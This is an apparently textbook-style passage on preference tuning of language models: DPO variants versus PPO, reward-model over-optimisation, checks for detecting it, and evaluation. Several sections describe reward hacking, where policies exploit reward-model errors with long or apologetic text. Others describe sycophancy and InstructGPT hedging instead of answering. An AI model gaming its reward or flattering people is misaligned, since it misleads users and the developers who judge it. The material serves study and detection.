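### When both responses become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can improve even when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls by a larger factor. Suppose labellers compared only A and C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, C 3.4% and B 87% has the same loss as the ideal policy. But A is half as likely as before tuning, and the policy mostly writes B, which the labellers never compared with anything.

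This would show up sooner with PPO, because the policy would write B often during training, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would rise. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that any ideal policy for a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that not every policy that minimises DPO's loss is ideal for that reward model. In their example, the probability of the preferred response falls from 50% to 10%, while the probability of a response that the reference model never writes rises to 90%.

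That example shows what the loss permits, which may differ from what training usually finds. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *KTO* that good and bad responses can both lose probability relative to the reference model when the learning rate is too high. Developers can track the preferred responses' probabilities during training and try a lower learning rate if they fall.

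### Labels that look certain

Many comparisons have only one label, so the preferred response appears certain to win. Like a reward model, DPO can always reduce its loss on such a comparison by widening the gap in implied reward between the two responses. A larger β slows the widening but does not stop it.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that a few extra labels may not help. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time (0.8³). The researchers argue that a reward model's scores stay finite in practice because developers restrain its training, so the KL penalty still has an effect in the next stage. DPO has no separate reward-model stage in which developers could do this.

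Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a target:

loss = (ln [π(w)/ρ(w)] − ln [π(l)/ρ(l)] − 1/(2β))²

Once the gap passes 1/(2β), widening it further increases IPO's loss. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often and people always prefer the same one. DPO's ideal policy writes that response every time, whatever β is. IPO's ideal policy writes it 62% of the time when β is 1, and 99% when β is 0.1.

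Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. IPO also does not fix the previous weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model.

Experiments on small language models suggest that DPO's results depend heavily on β. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from about 45% to 12% with β at 0.01. The paper proposes a competing method. Its models have at most about a billion parameters, so larger models may be less sensitive to β.

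### Responses from another model

Public preference datasets mostly contain responses by models other than the one a developer wants to tune. If that model would rarely write either response in a pair, the comparison gives little information about the responses it does write. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred responses, then using the result as the reference model.

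Xu and colleagues tested this and other remedies on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using the comparisons from Safe RLHF. They labelled the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate models scored the results, and a helpfulness score of 0 meant matching the model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
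| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe made the model safer but much less helpful, because it could no longer learn from them which of two acceptable answers was more useful.

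In iterated DPO, the policy generates new pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on the result. The updated policy then becomes the reference model for the next round. Online DPO generates and labels new responses for each batch. Both methods keep the data close to the policy's current outputs, but they require a judge and text generation during training, which standard DPO avoids. Xu and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, and so lost one of the main advantages of DPO, not needing a reward model. Two rounds made 99.7% of responses safe, but helpfulness never recovered.

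### Learning from a thumbs up or down

Many products let users vote a response up or down. Lambert notes that the Allen Institute for AI's public demos do this. DPO can't use these votes directly, because it needs two responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for single votes. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

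KTO assigns each response a value:

- thumbs up: σ(β × (ln [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] − z))
- thumbs down: σ(β × (z − ln [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]))

Training raises the average value. The reference point, z, is an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy makes well-liked responses more likely through a crude change that affects everything it writes, z rises too and cancels the gain. The program estimates z by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch, which avoids generating text.

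There are often many more votes of one kind than the other, so developers can weight the two kinds differently. When there is one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving each thumbs up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs down.

The KTO paper compares KTO with DPO by splitting existing comparisons into separate good and bad responses. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI judgements, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on a test of school mathematics after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. Other gains were less clear. On another dataset, KTO had a win rate of 65% and DPO had 60%, each with a margin of error of nearly four points.

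One explanation for why KTO does well with less information is that σ flattens at both ends, so KTO largely ignores responses whose implied reward is already extreme, many of which may carry wrong labels. But it may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for votes and for noisy or contradictory comparisons, and expect DPO to do better on clean ones. Lambert says developers do not often make extensive use of such alternatives to pairwise comparisons.

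### DPO and PPO compared

The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Stiennon's comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the DPO model's summaries to the PPO model's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on. In dialogue, DPO did roughly as well as choosing the best of 128 responses. The researchers had no good PPO model to compare it with there, because they could not get the public one they tried to do better than a smaller, untuned model.

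Two studies in 2024 found the opposite. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming.

| Study | Model | Data | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | Reddit summaries | GPT-4 preferred it to the human-written summary (%) | 61 | 57 |
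| Ivison and colleagues | Tulu 2, 13 billion | Average of five datasets | Average score on 11 benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | UltraFeedback | Average score on 11 benchmarks | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Anthropic's dialogues | GPT-4 preferred it to the other method (%) | 30 | 42 |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama, 34 billion | Competitive programming | Problems solved with ten submissions (%) | 0 | 22.4 |

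How well PPO was configured probably explains part of the conflict. On another set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO setup cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. They then normalised the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly moved the reference model towards the policy, which raised the share to 44.4%. A poorly configured PPO run can therefore do worse than DPO, or even worse than no tuning.

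PPO's advantage also depends on the task. It was largest in programming, where the policy can try new solutions and learn which ones work. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote mostly meaningless code. But a program checked the solutions, so PPO's advantage here is better evidence for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than for PPO on human preferences.

On preference data, Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference between PPO and DPO. PPO was ahead on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, early votes from Chatbot Arena, which made both models less safe. The choice of data mattered far more, as DPO's average score was 54.7 with the Chatbot Arena votes and 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

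PPO can also make use of a larger reward model and unlabelled prompts, which DPO can't. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, the policy's score on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, though its overall average rose by only 0.6 points. Training on unlabelled prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set raised the score to 62%. With a smaller reward model, prompts unlike those in its training data could make the results worse.

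A later review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), relies on these same two studies and concludes that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. Ivison's results don't support this well. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO led by 1.2 points, which tied for its largest lead. The review's claim that better data helps more than a better algorithm has stronger support.

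### Choosing a method

| Method | Data | Models used in training | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Comparisons for the reward model, plus prompts | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Throughout |
| DPO or IPO | Comparisons, ideally of the policy's own responses | Policy and reference model | None |
| Iterated or online DPO | Prompts and a judge | Policy and reference model, plus any model used as the judge | Each round or batch |
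| KTO | Responses marked good or bad | Policy and reference model | None |

A small team with a good set of comparisons should probably start with DPO. Anyone who can run supervised fine-tuning can run it, although they still need to try several learning rates and values of β. If the responses came from a different model, fine-tuning on the preferred ones first improves the result and takes little extra work. After the first DPO run, the next step is a round or two of iterated DPO. A company with many user votes but few comparisons has more reason to use KTO.

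PPO makes sense for a team that already has a strong reward model, many unlabelled prompts and engineers who can diagnose an unstable run. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* advises budgeting four to eight times the training cost for PPO. For most developers, the review recommends another variant, SimPO, which drops the reference model, adjusts for response length and requires a minimum margin between the two responses.

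For some tasks, teams can also create comparisons without labellers. Lambert suggests pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. For precise instructions, a developer can generate one response with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and another without it, then mark the one that follows the instruction as better.

Open projects took up DPO quickly. Ivison and colleagues list Tulu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the early models that used it, while Meta had used PPO for Llama 2's chat model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method for preference tuning, crediting its simplicity and efficiency. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO for Tulu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage lets the policy explore in mathematics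 and programming, so the developers lose less by using DPO for preferences. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Nemotron 3.5 Super kept reinforcement learning for preferences too. They were already running it at scale for other tasks, which makes the extra resources needed for a reward model easier to justify.

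## Detecting over-optimisation and collecting labels in rounds

The reward model's scores keep rising during over-optimisation, so developers need a second source of judgement to detect it. The main remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's outputs.

### Why a reward model fails under pressure

A reward model learns from responses that labellers compared, most of which came from early versions of the language model. Its errors may be small on similar text, but tuning makes high-scoring responses more likely whether they are good or just overrated by the reward model. As developers optimise harder, the language model produces a greater number of overrated responses.

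Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects. The first arises when each score is the response's true quality plus random error. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score, and tuning never makes the responses worse.

Quality actually declines when the policy produces text whose score no longer tracks quality as it did in the training data. If the reward model has learned to favour length, for example, the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing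 apologies.

### Comparing the score with people's choices

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against one of their early reward models. They trained summarisation policies with PPO, using a different KL penalty for each, so that the policies ended up at different distances from the supervised model. Labellers then chose between each policy's summaries and human-written ones, and the researchers compared how often the labellers preferred the policy's summaries with the rate the reward model predicted.

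Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell further and further below the reward model's prediction. Eventually, labellers tended to like summaries less when the reward model scored them higher. One policy was 250 nats from the supervised model. Since the summaries had at most about 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, which means the policy was typically over 150 times as likely as the supervised model to write each token it chose.

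When the researchers used best-of-n sampling to raise ROUGE, the older word-overlap measure, summary quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs from the supervised model but only about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from the tuned model. The reward models matched 62% of choices on the latter.

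This is the most direct evidence of over-optimisation in the early studies because people judged the results. But it covers one reward model and one task, and it needed new human comparisons for every policy.

### Two reward models from one dataset

To test for over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then tuned a policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score the policy's responses.

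The two reward models' scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored the policy's responses higher than the second did. The second had no influence on training, so the gap suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

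The test can miss problems because both halves of the data came from the same workers. If those workers liked responses with impressive but broken web links, both reward models would learn to reward them, and their scores would rise together. A growing gap is therefore good evidence of over-optimisation, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence against it.

In the same experiments, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the starting policy. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had optimised the starting policy for it. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence.

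The three lists of career ideas show the same pattern. The ideal policy with a penalty of 1 gains 0.65 points at 0.32 nats, or 1.14 points per unit of √KL. This ratio is 1.11 with a penalty of 0.5, and still 1.02 for the policy that always writes the best list.

A straight line on such a plot can help developers predict how far a policy must move to reach a given score. But the line shows only the reward model's scores, so the responses themselves may no longer be improving.

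Bai and colleagues also had workers compare versions of the policy from different points in their final runs. The workers preferred the later versions by much less than the reward model predicted. A good part of the gap arose because the predictions came from single responses added to existing conversations, while in the workers' test the competing models wrote all the replies. When the researchers scored the workers' conversations instead, the prediction came considerably closer to the workers' choices. Developers should therefore compare human judgements with reward model scores on the same text before attributing a gap to the reward model.

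### Formulas for the rise and fall

Fitting a curve to over-optimisation takes more human judgements than most teams could pay for, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

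The gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in the average gold score since the start of tuning, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to each curve after the experiment. Earlier formulas used β for the KL penalty, a different quantity that developers choose before training. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in all but one set of their reinforcement-learning experiments.

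At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the highest gold scores, α²/(4β) for best-of-n sampling and β × exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

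The following table uses made-up coefficients to show the shape of each curve:

| | Best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 4 | 20 |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Distance d where the gain has disappeared | 4 | 12.2 |
| KL divergence there (nats) | 16 | 148 |

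Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Stopping a little late does little harm because both curves are fairly flat near the top. Going 25% past the peak distance loses about 6% of the gain with best-of-n sampling and 3% with reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats. It still predicted the results well when they then tried up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

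Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

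Two of the findings limit how developers can use KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

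They publish one example that shows both over-optimisation and a weakness of the method. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice from ten responses was "A sponge", which is correct. Its top choice from 100 was about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Its top choice from 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model also scored that above the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, but the experiment treats its scores as correct. It also measures only the gap between two reward models of the same family, and the gap between a reward model and people could be larger or have a different shape.

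### Newer work on detection and remedies

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can optimise with a given number of comparisons. They again used a gold model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses.

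That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence is better for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

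Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify at most about 4.6 more nats. The theory assumes that labellers compare pairs chosen in advance, so it does not cover labels collected on the policy's new responses. They also did not test the theory with human labels or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

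DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also describes how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change as DPO and related methods move a model away from its reference. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well as the formula. Correcting for response length did not prevent win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse. Developers using DPO should therefore compare several checkpoints rather than assume the last one is best.

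Some researchers look for warning signs inside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, for eight over-optimised responses and eight normal ones, and the two groups looked clearly different. The paper's method feeds information from the hidden states to the reward model so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a monitor based on hidden states would work reliably.

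An ensemble is a more established remedy. Developers train several reward models and use their average score or a more cautious combination, such as the lowest score. A response that exploits an error in one model gains little if the others don't share the error. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Bai's split-half test has a similar weakness, because models trained on similar data share some of their errors. Running several reward models also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

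*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, argues that developers need to combine them. Limiting how far the policy moves does not repair an unreliable reward, and reshaping the reward fails under very aggressive optimisation. Developers also need new labels, because neither approach provides data on how people judge the policy's new responses.

### Collecting labels while the policy trains

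Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously. A run started with some comparisons of the original model's responses. As PPO changed the policy, the program sent its latest responses to labellers and kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them. Three quarters of the new labels were due by the halfway point, and training paused if labellers fell behind. The program retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass through all the labels collected so far.

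To see whether this helped, the researchers trained another policy with the same number of labels, all on responses from the original model. For the style tasks, labellers liked the two policies about equally. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the one trained with continuous collection 71% of the time according to the paper's text, but 64% according to its results table. The table gives 65% for news articles. The researchers noticed that the policy trained on the fixed set of labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

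These win rates are less certain than they look, because each compares a single pair of training runs and results varied a lot between runs. In the same table, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The labellers who judged these comparisons were also the ones who had rewarded copying.

Continuous collection was hard to run. Labelling, reward-model training and PPO all depended on each other, so a bug in one broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to fixed data to debug a problem, then switch back. By the time the checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

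Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be a better compromise. Developers would train the reward model on a batch of labelled responses, then keep the reward model fixed while they tuned the policy. They would then collect labels for a batch of responses from the tuned policy and repeat the process. Labellers could take longer over each batch, and developers could check the labels before using them. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach the following year.

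### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

In the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues had workers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. They called this "iterated online" training, although they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the previous one. They collected about 22,000 comparisons over roughly five weeks, all for helpfulness.

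The new labels covered the high-quality responses that earlier data lacked. They were also harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies.

Workers clearly preferred the resulting policy to earlier ones, but it had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings, each using 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons from the original model, while the other used an even split between the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Workers again clearly preferred the policy with the newer data. This is the best evidence in these studies that fresh labels help because of what they cover, not just because there are more of them, but it comes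 from a single pair of runs on helpfulness only.

A tuned policy may write less varied responses, leaving labellers less to choose between in each round. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk by showing labellers responses from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated how much rounds should help. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, the final gold score rises by

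β × d × ln k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, although the latter takes two extra rounds instead of one. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It must fail when the steps become very short, and the researchers did not test it.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of about 101,000 per batch, compared with about 4,400 a week in Anthropic's last phase. Labellers wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. As the data grew, the team trained better reward models and released five successive tuned versions internally, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each round of tuning, they collected new labels on the latest version's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them.

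| Study | When labels arrived | Labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | During PPO | Up to 60,000 per run | Retrained 19 times per run |
| Stiennon and colleagues | In large batches | 64,832 | Retrained between batches |
| Bai and colleagues, last phase | Over about five weeks | 22,000 | Retrained about weekly |
| *Llama 2* | In 14 weekly batches | 1,418,091 | Retrained as batches arrived |

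Meta's team used two inexpensive checks. First, they scored the policy with a second, more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no divergence between the two reward models' scores and suspected that the frequent updates were preventing it. Second, they included responses from both the old and new policies in the next labelling round, so the labels they were already paying for also showed which policy people preferred.

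Training in rounds can still make a model worse at some things. In *Llama 2*, each policy up to the third version trained only on the best responses from the version just before it, and RLHF-V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures. The paper also has no test like Anthropic's that separates the effect of fresh labels from that of more labels.

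### A checklist for a tuning run

In the RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert warns that an over-optimised run looks healthy if developers watch only the training reward. They should therefore plot the reward alongside measures the policy isn't trained on.

| What to plot | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Score from the training reward model and from a second one trained on other data | The first keeps rising while the second levels off or falls |
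| People's preference for the current policy over an earlier one | It falls, or lags well behind the rate the score predicts for the same responses |
| √KL from the reference model | It jumps, or keeps growing with no gain in people's preference |
| Response length and the frequency of stock phrases, such as apologies | Either climbs steadily along with the score |
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | It falls further than labellers' agreement with each other |

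To decide when to stop training, a team can save checkpoints throughout the run and have people compare them as soon as the two reward models begin to disagree. The checkpoint to keep is the last one that people clearly preferred to the one before it, even if the training reward was still rising. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points, so a smaller difference may be chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends supplementing the human judgements with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks before release.

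Developers need a new batch of labels when people no longer judge the policy to be improving but it still falls short of what the developers want, or when the reward model has become unreliable on the policy's responses. Lower accuracy alone does not prove that the reward model is unreliable, because good responses are harder to tell apart. If labellers also agree with each other less often on the new pairs, the reward model may be doing as well as it can. The new batch should include responses from earlier policies. Developers should also keep the old labels and set some of the new ones aside for testing, as Meta did with 1,000 labels from each batch.

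New labels won't help if labellers consistently reward copied sentences or sycophancy. Developers need to change the question, the instructions or the labellers before paying for another round.

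## Testing whether the tuned model is better

Tuning is designed to raise the reward model's scores, so those scores can't show whether the tuned model has become more useful. Developers usually ask people to compare its responses with another model's. In the early studies, people clearly preferred the tuned models. Researchers have since asked how much such preferences prove, because a model trained on human judgement may learn to please or convince people without becoming more accurate.

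### The early results

The table shows how often labellers preferred the tuned model in each comparison.

| Tuned model | Compared with | Preferred the tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Human-written summaries | 61 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7 billion | Human-written summaries, adjusted for length | About 65 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 of the same size | 85 |
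| InstructGPT, 175 billion | The same GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71 |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI's supervised model | 73 |
| Anthropic's final 2022 model | Professional writers | About 57 |

In the summarisation study, labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred a tuned model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The tuned models had learned to write longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the preference for the tuned models fell by about five percentage points. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter tuned model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

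That model also did well on news articles, although it had not been tuned on them. Its summaries nearly matched those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, while using about half as many tokens. But the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written examples, so it is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning on those would have worked as well as preference tuning.

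Labellers in the InstructGPT study preferred the outputs of even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result reflects GPT-3's weakness as much as the benefit of preference tuning, since GPT-3 was a base model that often continued a request instead of answering it. The comparison with a well-prompted GPT-3 is fairer, because two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for prompts that made it follow instructions, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. The 73% win rate against the supervised model is even more informative, because both models had learned from written demonstrations but only one was then tuned on preferences.

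Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers mark specific faults. In tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

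Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, and its crowdworkers preferred the tuned model's responses slightly more often than the writers'. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because nobody was trying to make the model fail and the conversations may not represent real work.

### Skills lost and gained

Tuning can make a model better at the requests labellers judge but worse at other tasks. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 with PPO alone, its results fell on reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Researchers call this an alignment tax. Mixing pretraining text into the tuning reduced the declines, and the tuned model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on translation and two reading tests.

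Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran seven public benchmarks before and after tuning and found that the effect depended on the size of the model. Small models got much worse. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained a few. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which the large models did not improve. Tuning for conversation also made models that had already trained on code better at programming, presumably because they became better at following instructions.

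Size is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic's large models improved on HellaSwag without pretraining text mixed into the tuning, while OpenAI's needed it to avoid a loss. The companies used different prompts, labels and training settings, and neither study separates the effects of these differences. A developer can't assume that a large model is safe from such losses, so the old benchmarks need to be rerun after tuning.

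### Judges who did not train the model

The early win rates have a weakness because many of the labellers who judged the tuned policy had also supplied the choices used to train its reward model. The policy learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly. If those labellers had a bad habit, such as rewarding copied sentences in 2019, the policy would learn to produce what they wrongly favoured, and they would approve of the result.

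OpenAI's main check was to ask people who had supplied no training data to compare the models' outputs. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the labellers who had supplied the data did. Reward models were also nearly as accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers whose data they had not been trained on. Both results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the new labellers came from the same hiring companies, so the two groups could share tastes that other people don't have.

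The choice of test prompts can also favour one model. Customers had written the test prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, so Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Neither set represents the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

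Researchers can also read the responses to find faults that don't show up in a win rate. When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility. Labellers following those instructions would be unlikely to report the hedging as a problem.

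### Public voting sites

Voting sites offer many more judges than a developer can hire. A visitor enters a request, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as in reward model training, but gives a score to each language model instead of each response. Voters judge responses to their own requests, without instructions from the developer.

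In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known site, and found that it let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the highest score tends to overstate how good a model is, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equal versions each have a measured score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

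The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others', which gave those companies more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of data from the site in a training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore climb the ranking by learning what the site's visitors ask for and like. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site and had complained that visitors saw them too rarely.

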